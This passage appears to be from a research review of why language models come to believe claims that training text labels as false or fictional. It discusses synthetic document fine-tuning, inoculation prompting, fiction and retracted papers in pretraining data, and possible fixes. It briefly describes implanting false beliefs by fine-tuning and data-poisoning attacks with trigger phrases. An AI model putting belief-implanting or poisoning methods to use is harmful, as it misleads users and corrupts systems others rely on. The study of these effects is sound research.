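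With corrections, training on the tokens that name Noah Lyles makes the true answer more likely, while training on the surrounding article still makes Sheeran more likely. If the model can't distinguish the corrections from the article, its answers should reflect how often and how predictably each name appears. If it can, its answer should depend on whether a question about the race more closely resembles the corrections or the article. Both cases allow for the partial success that Mayne and colleagues observed, but the toy example is too simple to predict the size of the effect.

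Distance could weaken the frame's signal. A notice at the top of a document can still influence a token hundreds of words later through attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. But by then the article has mentioned Sheeran's victory several times, and those mentions help predict the next word more than the notice does. If the notice comes only after the claim, $s$ is zero.

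But distance can't be the main problem, because repeated negations put a denial right next to every relevant sentence and still led to about the same level of belief.

### Why the learning rate might matter

The learning rate does not affect how the toy example divides its change. Every step goes in the same direction, so larger steps only reach $z = 4$ sooner. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the same for gradient descent in their linear models with losses such as squared error, for any step size or batch size. Sutradhar and Roger's finding that a low learning rate kept claims from leaking therefore needs further explanation.

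A higher learning rate may take training further in the same number of steps. For $s = 1$, continuing from $z = 4$ to $z = 8$ raises the framed probability from 98.2% to 99.97%, a difference that no ordinary test would detect, but it raises the unframed probability from 50% to 88%. A comparison of learning rates could then find the same level of belief with the frame and very different levels without it, as the study's comparison did.

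The optimiser may also contribute. Sutradhar and Roger used AdamW, which scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. In the toy example, this makes $a$ and $b$ move by equal amounts, which cancels the advantage of a strong frame and changes $a$'s share to $1/(1+s)$. For $s = 3$ the unframed probability ends at 12% instead of 4%, but for $s = 0.5$ it drops from 92% to 79%. Gunasekar and colleagues gave examples, for several methods other than plain gradient descent, in which the step size changes which solution training reaches.

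Real networks can also change how strongly they represent the frame during training, whereas the toy example keeps $s$ fixed. This makes the toy example wrong about at least one result. In it, more training on framed text always raises $a$, so leakage can only increase. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports the opposite for one set of traits, such as French and playfulness. With larger training sets, irrelevant prompts did more to keep these traits from appearing in other contexts. The experiments with Spanish and capital letters showed no clear trend.

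### Competing explanations

The toy example shows how a weak frame could fail, but not why frames in real documents are weak. Researchers have proposed four explanations, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | Counterpart in the toy example | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Training is biased towards representing claims as true | Training raises $a$ even from a conditional solution | Keeping unframed denials in the data |
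| Models have had little practice with such annotations | $s$ is small but could grow | Many labelled claims, with other text that confirms the labels |
| Fine-tuning departs from Bayesian learning | Training raises $a$ more than the evidence justifies | Smaller steps and more varied data |
| The frame brings out no role to absorb the content | No strong $b$ is available | An instruction to pretend |

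**A bias towards truth.** Mayne and colleagues argue that solutions in which the model denies the claim are possible but unstable. To test this, they took the model from the Vesuvius experiment after it had learned to fit the documents while denying the eruption, removed the 150 questions, and continued training on the documents alone. The model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. Across the claims they tested, belief rose most for the most plausible ones, which were also the ones where annotations had done least to prevent belief.

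The toy example would not behave like this. After training with unframed examples and $s = 1$, it has $a \approx -3.6$ and $b \approx 7.6$. If the unframed examples then stop and training continues to $z = 6$, the unframed probability reaches only about 7%. Something must be moving the real model away from the conditional solution. It could be a mild pull towards smaller weight changes, since the conditional solution is 7.6 units from the start and the closest solution is 5.7. It could also be noise in the updates.

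Mayne and colleagues don't settle where the bias comes from, so their account describes what training does more than it explains why. Still, it is the only one of the four accounts with a direct test of its main prediction. The test covers further training on the same framed documents, so it doesn't show whether a model would lose a correctly learned label during unrelated training, which is more common in practice.

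Tan and colleagues make a similar suggestion about behaviour, that models generalise broadly by default, possibly because a general solution is more stable than one that applies only in a narrow context. If that is right, the bias may favour whatever applies everywhere, and a claim would come to look true simply because the model learned it without conditions. Local negation helps test this explanation. A bias specifically towards truth should make it harder to learn that Sheeran did not win, while a bias towards general solutions should make that denial easy to learn. The denial was easy to learn, which favours the second explanation.

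Models may fail to discount labelled content because they lack practice at it. One *Negation Neglect* researcher favours this explanation, which predicts that a model will respond better to a label once the label has proved informative across many claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar effect with meaningless tags, possibly because earlier training changed which gradients aligned. Prompt-conditioned SDF also improved on new claims as the number of training claims grew, although that result concerns using a tag, not discounting one.

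This explanation has to distinguish understanding an annotation from letting it limit what the model stores. Models already understand these annotations when they read them in a prompt, so they would lack practice only at the second skill. Mayne and colleagues' small attempt to provide that practice counts against the explanation, but it may have used too few claims, since Sutradhar and Roger's models were still improving after thousands.

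**A departure from Bayesian learning.** A simple calculation makes more precise the objection that the fine-tuning in *Negation Neglect* strays from Bayesian updating. Let $H_c$ be the hypothesis that the claim appears only in documents marked as false, and $H_u$ the hypothesis that it holds everywhere. After the framed documents $D$,

$$\frac{P(H_c \mid D)}{P(H_u \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_c)}{P(D \mid H_u)} \cdot \frac{P(H_c)}{P(H_u)}.$$

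If both hypotheses predict the documents equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, so the odds don't change and a Bayesian learner has no reason to move towards $H_u$. It should keep rejecting the claim about Sheeran's medal, which contradicts a well-documented result, but it can be less certain about Holloway, of whom it knows nothing. The sharp rise in belief in absurd claims therefore clearly departs from this ideal.

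It is less clear whether smaller steps would remove the departure. Sutradhar and Roger's learning-rate results only partly support the objection, and Penman's negations failed at a learning rate that is ordinary for adapters. Annotated negations have not been tested with both small steps and very varied data on many subjects, which is the combination the objection requires.

In Slocum and colleagues' view, an instruction to pretend brings out a role, and the role absorbs the training updates. If so, a warning alone brings out no such role, and the updates change what the model says in its normal character. This account correctly predicts that warnings fail where instructions to pretend succeed. Tan and colleagues point to a possible parallel in gradient routing, a method that masks some gradients so that training stores a trait in a chosen part of the network.

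This explanation fits less well with the experiment in which Mayne and colleagues described the claim in the user's message without mentioning pretending. The simpler explanation, that a prompt containing the claim already makes the claim easy to predict, covers both cases. In the toy example, $z$ would then start near 4, and neither weight would need to change. Tan and colleagues saw something like this during training. When they inoculated a small Qwen model against Spanish, the probability of capitalised English answers to a neutral prompt quickly approached 100%, while the probability of Spanish answers without capitals soon stopped rising.

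The mere presence of a system prompt during pretend training may also have mattered. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* notes that a model can tie what it learns to the special tokens that mark off a system prompt, even when the prompt's wording varies. Removing the system prompt could therefore have hidden the claim whether or not a role was involved.

A further test could distinguish between these explanations. After pretend training, researchers could restore the instruction to pretend but leave out the false account, then ask about the claim. The model should state the claim if it had learned the content as part of a role, but not if it had only been following the prompt, which no longer contains the false account. Researchers could repeat the test with an unrelated system prompt to check for the effect of the special tokens.

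Presenting false content as a story does not seem enough to make a model confine that content to a role. Sutradhar and Roger report that models acted on false facts more often when the facts were written in a narrative style. Those models had been trained to believe whatever appeared inside a particular tag, so this is only indirect evidence about stories in training data.

### Reading the same document in a prompt

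When a framed document is in the prompt, the model computes

$$p_{\theta_0}(\text{answer} \mid f, c, q),$$

where $q$ is the question and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. Here attention can combine the warning with the claim. After training, the model computes $p_{\theta_1}(\text{answer} \mid q)$ from weights that the loss never required to store the two together.

Before training on labelled documents, a model already has the means to apply a negation to a claim. *How Language Models Process Negation* found that open-weight models contain internal components that handle negation correctly, even though the models often answer questions involving negation wrongly. The errors came from attention modules in the later layers that promoted simple shortcuts, and disabling those modules greatly improved accuracy. This could help explain why Mayne and colleagues' models mostly rejected a false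 story in the prompt but were still somewhat affected by it. During training, the model uses the same components to predict a document's next words, but applying the negation would not improve the prediction, because a story continues the same way whether or not it is true.

The difference between reading and training also appears with unframed information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) built new datasets and gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, though not always. For example, fine-tuned models could infer the reverse of a stated relation when it belonged to a larger set of connected facts.

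Lampinen and Chaudhry improved fine-tuning by having a model draw inferences from the information in its prompt and adding those inferences to the training data. For a framed document, one inference might be that Lyles won the race and that the story about Sheeran was invented. A model trained on that inference would learn to predict the denial itself. The in-context distillation that succeeded in Penman's experiments works similarly.

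## Fiction, satire and fan-written worlds in pretraining data, and what finished models say

Pretraining data contains far more invented text than any of the fine-tuning experiments used. Some of it is clearly labelled and some is not labelled at all, but other documents in the same data often show that it is invented. It is therefore hard to tell how much a label contributed to a finished model's right or wrong answer about invented content.

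### How much invented text there is

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets, into 24 formats. They had a large Llama model label a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller classifier to copy its labels. Creative writing, which covers short stories, novel chapters, poems and song lyrics, made up 1.9% of the text.

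Developers usually filter web text for quality before training, and the choice of filter changes this share considerably. The DCLM filter, which favours text resembling a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations, raised it to 5.4%. FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational value, lowered it to 1.3%. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, the open model OLMo 2 used the 10% of web pages that the DCLM filter ranked highest. If 5.4% is about right for those pages, each trillion tokens from them includes around 54 billion tokens of creative writing, compared with the 20 million tokens Slocum and colleagues used to implant a claim.

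These percentages leave out a lot of invented text. None of the 24 formats is for satire, fan wikis or alternative history. A satirical report could end up among the news articles, and a fan wiki page in a neutral style could count as a "knowledge article", the same format as a Wikipedia page. Wettig and colleagues also labelled pages by topic, but the topic labels don't identify fiction either, because the labelling instructions put a book excerpt about a first date under social life, not literature.

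Books used to be a separate and prominent source of training data. Roland and So (2026) note in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT learned from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels. They also cite a 2023 investigation in *The Atlantic* that found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

Newer open datasets can be harder to assess. The report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from web pages. The mix has no separate source for novels, and the developers sorted its web pages by topic but not by format, so even this unusually open dataset has no figure for its share of fiction.

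There is only a rough indication of how much pretraining text describes fan-written worlds. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on a collection of public domain and openly licensed text, reports downloading about 330,000 wikis outside the Wikimedia family, which includes Wikipedia. These wikis often describe games, television series and other invented worlds, but many cover real subjects.

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, describe the narrative content of pretraining corpora as largely unexplored. They scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, on 12 features of storytelling. The scores can't show what percentage of the corpus is fiction, because the researchers deliberately oversampled narrative and because many narratives are true.

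### Labels, and signs in the text itself

Library catalogues often don't record whether a book is a novel. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 1,075,899 volumes from Harvard Library, of which only 9.88% have any form or genre in their catalogue record. A classifier assigned 23.76% of the volumes to "language and literature", but that class includes grammars and literary criticism as well as novels.

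Labels can also get lost while developers prepare the data. They usually cut long texts into pieces that fit the model's training window, so most pieces of a novel won't include the title page.

Removing duplicates could have a similar effect. When the Olmo 3 developers found nearly identical web pages, such as copies of an article that differ only in their headers or footers, they kept the most recently crawled copy. If one copy of a satirical article has a notice saying it is satire and another does not, the crawl date may determine which one stays in the training data. They also removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one occurrence of each. This removes menus and other boilerplate, but it could also remove a long standard disclaimer from most of the pages that carry it. Nobody seems to have measured how often either step separates a text from its label.

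A story can be recognisable without a label. Wettig and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on page text alone, without web addresses. On pages where the large Llama model was confident, this version agreed with it 88.9% of the time overall and at least 80.2% for every format, including creative writing. The classifier has only 140 million parameters, so a large language model can presumably recognise most stories too. But the experiments with warnings show that a model can recognise a document's status when asked and still learn its content as fact.

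Short excerpts are probably harder to recognise as fiction. Johnson and colleagues found that creative writing scores high on telling events from a character's point of view, but so do personal blogs and user reviews, which are usually meant as fact. Creative writing also varied as much on the features they measured as the whole sample did, so a model couldn't identify invented content from narrative style alone.

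### Finished models know famous fiction

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat models can tell real things from fictional ones, using much the same questions as Sutradhar and Roger. Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance. On average, it gave real things a probability 84.8 percentage points higher than well-known fictional ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 86.5 points.

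Some readers of *Negation Neglect* cite Harry Potter as a reason to doubt that the effect extends to pretraining. The example shows that models learn somewhere in training that famous stories are fiction, but it can't establish that they learn this from labels on the stories, because famous stories also attract the most reviews, encyclopedia articles and discussion.

Later training can disturb this knowledge. Nutter and colleagues trained the models on synthetic documents about AI systems with habits such as promoting themselves or favouring animal welfare. These documents were unrelated to Harry Potter or *Blade Runner*.

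| Version of Qwen3-14B | Chance that Harry Potter is real | Chance that the Tyrell Corporation is real |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chat model | 1% | 3% |
| Chat model trained on the documents | 55% | 53% |
| Chat model with weight changes learned on the pretrained model | 25% | 18% |

For the last row, the researchers trained an adapter on the model before it learned to chat, then added the weight changes to the chat model. Because this did less damage, they suspect the usual method interferes with what the model learned in post-training (the training that follows pretraining). The masked tag from the standard SDF recipe also helped, lowering the chat model's average probability for known fiction from 51.7% to 25.7%.

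These increases are much larger than the one Sutradhar and Roger found after training on a single false claim. The two groups used different documents and models, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Whatever the reason, a developer who trains a finished chat model on synthetic documents could make it worse at recognising fiction that the documents never mention.

A more basic limitation is that these tests only cover whether something exists. If a detective novel sets an invented murder in a real hotel, a model could identify the detective as fictional but still mention the murder when asked about the hotel's history. That error would resemble the claim about Ed Sheeran, which attributes an invented achievement to a real person. There seem to be no published figures on how often models make such errors or repeat satire they were trained on.

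### Satire and hoaxes found through search

The best-known cases of AI systems repeating satire came from search results, not training. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, advised people to eat a small rock every day and to put glue on pizza. The advice about rocks came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, and the advice about glue came from an old joke on Reddit. The system retrieved these pages when users searched, and the model wrote its summaries with the text in its prompt. The model misused text it was given, so the episode can't show what a model learns from training on satire.

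An experiment with an invented disease is harder to classify. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and colleagues made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints about it. The preprints included obvious jokes, such as thanking colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated "This entire paper is made up".

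By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania a "relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not name the disease. The account gives examples but does not report how often the models answered this way.

The chatbots probably found the posts through search rather than neglecting a label in their training data. Only a few months passed between the posts and the answers, and a model's training data usually ends some months before its release. Repeating the test with a newer model would raise a different problem. The disease now has its own Wikipedia page, and other scientists have cited the preprints, apparently without reading them. The newer model's training data may therefore contain the labelled originals,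 papers that treat the disease as real, and articles explaining the hoax.

Researchers can separate the two routes by testing a model without search access on claims published well before its training data ends. If it repeats a claim too specific to guess, the claim must have come from its weights. With search turned on, the same answer could come from either route. Some errors through search are likely even if training preserved every label, because the models in *Negation Neglect* sometimes asserted false claims even with the labelled documents in the prompt.

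### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it often leaves the text online and adds a notice at the top. The retracted paper then resembles the false documents that experimenters label with warnings, except that it was usually written in earnest and other people have discussed it.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the title and abstract of each of 161 retracted articles and asked whether the article had been retracted. These were among the retracted articles with the most social media attention. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

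| Model | Articles it identified as retracted |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

All three models recognised the same 14 retractions, far more than chance would produce, and all three missed 125 of the articles. They had learned about some retractions rather than simply guessing, because they almost never reported a retraction for ordinary articles. Given the titles and abstracts of a benchmark set of 34,070 articles, they made 28 false claims of retraction and gave 48,803 correct answers. However, their explanations were often wrong. Gemma gave data fabrication as a reason for the retraction of a paper on superconductivity, but the journal's notice did not mention it.

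Three articles in the benchmark set turned out to have been retracted, and their titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the models were given the full texts, eight of their nine answers about these articles were correct. These models, like those in the warning experiments, usually detected a label in the prompt.

The low scores may understate what the models had learned about the retractions. The prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text showed no sign of a retraction. They may have checked the abstract for a retraction notice instead of using what they had learned in training. A question that gave only the authors and the subject might have produced more correct answers.

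The models probably couldn't have made up for a missing notice by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked Gemma whether ordinary articles contained clear errors in their methods, it reported them in at least 97% of the articles from each of eight journals, too many for its answers to identify the papers that deserve less trust.

Thelwall's test measures whether a model remembers the label, not whether it believes the finding. Thelwall also cites an earlier 2025 study suggesting that models might never consider an article's retraction when asked a relevant question. The *Negation Neglect* researchers looked at something similar in rough early experiments that they did not publish. One of them recalls cases in which a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about its subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the study itself.

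If that happens often, it would be a close natural parallel to the fine-tuning results, with the label and the content both in the weights but not connected when someone asks an ordinary question. But the recollection includes no counts, and there are other possible explanations. The model may have trained on copies of the paper from before the retraction, or on other papers that cite its finding. Journals also retract papers for reasons such as plagiarism, which have no bearing on whether the finding is true.

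### Why clean cases are rare

One reader of *Negation Neglect* described a hypothetical case that would clearly show fiction changing what a model believes. In it, a novel has Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic medal, the training data contains enough copies for the model to memorise it, and nobody has written online that the real Sheeran never won one. If the model's answers to users then presented the medal as real, the novel would be the only plausible source.

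Real training data rarely meets these conditions, and this can bias the result in either direction. Unlabelled copies, and articles that repeat a claim in earnest, can make a model believe the claim even if it treats every labelled copy correctly. Reviews and encyclopedia articles, by contrast, often mark a claim as fictional in the same sentence that states it, which may teach the model that the claim is fictional even if it learned nothing from labels on the story.

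In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models usually needed thousands of documents before they believed a claim. Text that appears often enough to have this effect usually comes from a popular work, which people have also reviewed and discussed. An obscure story may have no commentary, but the model may never learn it. In that case, a correct answer would not show that the model had understood the label.

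### Tracing an answer through an open corpus

The *Negation Neglect* team considered experiments of this kind early in the project but decided the confounding factors were too awkward. One team member suggests searching the training data of the Olmo models for an example, since that data is public.

1. Collect invented claims from novels, satire, fan wikis and retracted papers, preferably claims about real people and places. A ready-made source for simpler cases is *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), which assembled statements about fictional cities, medicines and words, many of them probably present in training data.
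2. Ask the model about each claim with search turned off, in several wordings that don't mention the original work. Include similar claims that appear nowhere in the data, to measure how often the model arrives at a false answer by guessing.
3. Find every training document that mentions the claim. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) shows that an exact-phrase index can cover hundreds of billions of tokens. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so a further search should look for documents in which the relevant names occur together.
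4. Sort these documents by whether they label the claim as invented, present it as fact, mark its status within the sentence or correct it.
5. Compare the belief rate for claims that occur only in labelled documents with the rates for unlabelled claims and for claims that never occur.

The index in the third step covers about 600 billion tokens of public text, including novels and Reddit discussions, and stands in for pretraining data that companies keep private. With Olmo 3, researchers could index the actual training documents, because the released mix includes every document that contributed at least one token to the training run.

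The search would also have to cover post-training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traced the stock vocabulary of Olmo 3's stories, such as the recurring lighthouses, to 3,053 examples, only 3.8% of the stories in its post-training data. A search limited to web pages would have missed these examples. The finding concerns style, not belief, but it shows that a small group of documents late in training can visibly influence a model's output.

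Even a complete search would show only a correlation, since claims found only in labelled documents may differ from other claims in plausibility or popularity. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train matching models with and without the labelled documents. Roland and So did this on a small scale by comparing a BERT model trained on Wikipedia alone with one trained on Wikipedia and novels. They studied how the novels affected the model's language, particularly how it produces characters, rather than its answers to factual questions. A similar pair of models could show whether training on novels makes a model more likely to state their fictional claims as fact.

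## Whether the fine-tuning results hold for pretraining

Qwen3-14B gives Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, although it has probably trained on a great deal of text that treats Hogwarts as real. Some readers of *Negation Neglect* conclude from such cases that its fine-tuning results don't extend to pretraining. They argue that if labels marking text as fiction or false had as little effect in pretraining as in the fine-tuning runs, models would struggle to tell fiction from fact, which they don't.

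The objection applies to fiction beyond Harry Potter. Pretraining data contains thousands of times more creative writing than the amount of synthetic text needed to implant one claim by fine-tuning. If even a small part of that writing affected factual answers, users would probably see invented events constantly. Models also accept real events that would have seemed absurd beforehand, whereas absurd claims are the hardest to implant with synthetic documents. One reader took this as a sign that pretraining and synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) work differently.

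Another reader suggested that this is because pretraining text about the 2024 Olympics names Noah Lyles as the 100m winner. A model that made Sheeran more likely in every context would predict that text worse, so it has to learn which contexts call for which name. In the main fine-tuning experiments, hardly any text names Lyles, so the model can name Sheeran as the winner in every context without predicting its training text any worse.

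One of the *Negation Neglect* researchers replied that many documents describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model could learn that he is fictional from those documents alone.

The explanation about Lyles supports the same conclusion. If competing text keeps Sheeran out of factual answers, the frame isn't protecting the model, and fiction with no competing text should change what a model believes in pretraining too. The disagreement is therefore about how much competing text it takes to prevent a belief, how much fiction it takes to produce one, and how often real fiction is plentiful enough, with little enough competing text, to do so.

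### How the two kinds of training differ

| | Fine-tuning on false documents | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about one claim | Usually thousands, all written to the same brief | From one to a great many, by unconnected writers |
| Share of the training text | Often half or more | Tiny for almost any single claim |
| Text behind each update | A handful of documents | Usually millions of tokens on many subjects |
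| Order | After the model has learned the true version and how to chat | Mixed with the true version, before chat training |
| Contradicting text | Usually just the warnings | Plentiful for famous works, often missing for others |

Most of these differences should make fine-tuning more likely to produce a false belief. The effect of the learning rate is harder to judge. Penman's long fine-tuning runs used $5 \times 10^{-5}$, while Krestnikov trained small models from scratch at $3 \times 10^{-4}$, six times higher. These nominal rates don't support some readers' suspicion that fine-tuning takes overly large steps compared with pretraining, but they aren't directly comparable, since an adapter trains different weights from a full model. The amount of text behind each step may matter more. Slocum and colleagues typically used batches of eight documents, so a single claim could dominate an update.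 In a pretraining batch, the same claim would be mixed with text on thousands of other subjects.

The order of training could matter in two ways. First, in the Vesuvius experiment, the model came to believe in the eruption only after the researchers removed the questions with correct answers. Developers don't normally remove text that contradicts a false claim partway through pretraining. Second, chat training follows pretraining, and one of the *Negation Neglect* researchers suspects that it helps models treat fiction as fiction. Nutter and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since training on synthetic documents blurred the line between real and fictional things much more when it was done directly on the chat model.

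### Rival accounts in the same mix

A simple calculation shows what to expect from a model that ignores frames altogether. Suppose the training text gives the false version of a fact $n_f$ times and the true version $n_t$ times, in contexts the model doesn't distinguish. If the model gives the false version a probability $p$, its loss on these statements is

$$-n_f \log p - n_t \log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at

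$$p = \frac{n_f}{n_f + n_t}.$$

$p$ goes to 1 when there are no true statements, and is 0.1 when there are nine true statements for each false one. A model could therefore ignore every label in its training data and still be right about most things, as long as true accounts far outnumber false ones.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied this proportion directly. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on text about 52 subjects, written in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Some of the text gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France, and none of it was labelled as fiction or false.

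| Share of text with the wrong answer | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Typically 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version. Roughly a tenth of the rest were wrong in the first row and between a third and a half in the second, which is close to what the formula predicts. Even when all the text was wrong, the models sometimes gave the true answer, presumably because they had learned it earlier.

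In this experiment, the model's preference shifted more on concrete, widely known facts than on specialised ones. These shifts tended to come suddenly, after long stretches in which the preference hardly moved.

One *Negation Neglect* researcher recalls unpublished runs in which half of the documents denied the claim locally, and belief in the more outlandish claims ended near 0%. The formula would give 50%, so something else must have favoured the denials. Prior knowledge probably helped, because the model's earlier training already made it implausible that a pop singer had won an Olympic sprint. But prior knowledge can't fully explain why an even mix did so much better than in *Layer of Truth*, since earlier training supports Paris being the capital of France just as strongly. The *Layer of Truth* models were also much smaller, and the rival text named another answer instead of denying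 the false one.

The recollection doesn't cover plausible claims, which matter more for fiction. A novelist who invents a lawsuit against a real company wants readers to find it believable.

### How many documents it takes

Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens, to produce a belief. With 10,000 documents, the model firmly believed the subtle claims and the claims about events before its cutoff, at least on open questions and multiple choice. Belief in egregious claims was still rising at 40,000 documents.

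These are large amounts for a novel. A claim that fills two pages takes up about 800 tokens, so it would need 1,250 copies to reach 1 million tokens, and deduplication would remove most of them. A claim that runs through a whole 100,000-word novel, which is about 130,000 tokens, would need eight copies.

However, these amounts are very small compared with a whole pretraining corpus. Five million tokens is less than a millionth of Olmo 3's training mix. If belief depends on a claim's share of the training text, almost no single fictional claim could reach the level used in fine-tuning, but popular fiction could easily reach it if belief depends on the number of documents.

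The evidence is mixed. When Slocum and colleagues mixed 8,000 synthetic documents with increasing amounts of unrelated web text, the model became less preoccupied with the topic but believed the claim as much as before. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used several of the same claims, reports that adding unrelated text also affected belief. Neither study diluted the documents nearly as much as pretraining would. Research on data poisoning, which uses much larger datasets, hints that dilution may matter little, because the number of malicious documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. But those attacks usually train the model to respond to an odd trigger phrase that appears in no other text, so there are no true accounts to contradict the malicious documents.

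### Invented events among ordinary web pages

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, came closer to pretraining conditions. They had GPT-4o invent 100 realistic events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn the fact sheets into news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained Llama and Gemma models that had not been through chat training. Only 5% of the training samples were about the invented events, and the rest were general web text. The invented documents were meant to pass for ordinary web pages, so this experiment tests content that is not labelled as fiction or false.

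After training on the documents alone, the models did better on four-option questions about the events, and larger models improved more. Training only on the web text did not produce this improvement. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without seeing the relevant document.

The researchers doubt, however, that the models had simply learned the facts. In one version they left a third of the events out of training, and accuracy on questions about those events rose almost as much as on questions about the events in the training data. The models may have learned what GPT-4o's invented events tend to be like, which would help them guess the right option. The researchers also suspect that documents about different events overlapped more than they had intended.

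Another reason not to treat these scores as belief rates is that a question about who led an invented expedition is worded as if the expedition were real. A model could pick the right name even if it believes the expedition was made up.

When the invented documents made up 50% or 100% of the training text, the models seemed to memorise them word for word without ever getting better at related text. A larger share therefore doesn't automatically lead to more usable knowledge, although here it also meant repeating each document more often, because the collection was small. The fact sheets, which state everything plainly in lists, helped least with the questions, even though the models had memorised most of them. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that varied documents helped most with indirect reasoning. Models may therefore learn a fictional event more deeply when many people retell it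 in different ways than when it appears in a list on a fan site.

### Teaching models to heed a label

Pretraining might also protect a model by giving it practice with labels, teaching it that other text tends to contradict whatever follows a label. *Negation Neglect* tried providing such practice on a small scale and got mixed to negative results, but the attempt may have been too small.

A reader compared the problem to the reversal curse, which enough examples of the missing inference can fix, and expects the same fix to work for labels. That could take thousands of claims, judging by how long the tag that Sutradhar and Roger trained kept improving.

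If models learn to heed labels by seeing them often, familiar labels could work better than the notices that experimenters write. A great many web pages have "a novel by" before a plot summary, but very few begin by declaring that everything below is false. However, the one informal test with novelists' names found little effect beyond that of differences in wording.

### Which fiction is most exposed

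Fantasy is probably the kind of fiction least likely to change what a model believes. Its claims contradict what the model has learned elsewhere, and successful fantasy attracts reviews, encyclopedia entries and interviews that call it fiction. Obscure stories are also fairly safe, because a model may never learn their contents. The fiction most likely to change a model's beliefs is plausible, appears often in the training data, and is seldom described as fiction in other text.

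A single book rarely combines all three, because widely read books get discussed. Conventions shared by many works are more likely to. In crime dramas, for instance, the police often refuse to take a missing-person report until 24 hours have passed. That convention has often been corrected, but a less famous one from courtroom or hospital dramas may never have been. Invented episodes in the lives of minor historical figures may also go uncorrected, as may satirical reports about real companies that other sites copy without the satire notice. All of these claims concern something real, so a user could easily ask about them without mentioning any story.

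Consistency among false claims adds to the risk. In further experiments with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the possible wrong answers the same but changed how the training text chose among them. When the model could learn the pattern behind the choice, the correct answer's share of the probability fell from about 55% to about 43%, where 50% is neutral. The correct answer was still more probable than the chosen wrong answer taken alone. Fans keep long-running fictional worlds consistent, which makes those worlds easier to predict than scattered errors.

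Entirely invented people and places, like Holloway the dentist, have no true version to compete with. A model that believes they are real does less harm, because few people would ask about them without knowing the story.

### What a corpus builder could do

Of the options, rewriting false claims as local negations has the best results. For hoaxes, retracted papers and debunked rumours, a language model could do the rewriting automatically. Fan wikis could have "in the series" added to each sentence. Treating novels this way would ruin them as examples of how to write fiction.

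Developers can add true accounts to the training data alongside the false ones. This needs no change to the novels, but someone has to identify the claims and write enough about the truth. The limited success of corrections in *Negation Neglect* and the results in *Layer of Truth* suggest that a few mentions won't be enough. Tian and Rizoiu found that correcting a model restored its factual answers but not always the decisions that depended on them. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues blame hallucinations on unbalanced pretraining data, which leads models to assign low probability to some truths and high probability to some falsehoods. They propose to correct these probabilities by adding reinforcement learning to pretraining, though they address factual errors in general and don't single out fiction.

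Text that discusses the fiction as fiction suits novels better, since it can cover invented people for whom there is no true account. A language model could write a few summaries of each book that name the author and describe the characters as invented. The Harry Potter case suggests this could work, but we can't separate the effect of such text from the effect of everything else written about the books. Penman's distillation runs are more direct evidence, since training on answers that called the content fictional almost always led the model to treat it as fiction. The Vesuvius result suggests spreading such text throughout training, or at least continuing it for as long as the novels appear.

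Tagging every document with its source is easy, and some developers already do it. Models can learn to trust text with a particular tag less when other text contradicts it, but the effect was small. Nobody has shown that tagging documents as fiction in pretraining keeps their claims out of a model's factual answers.

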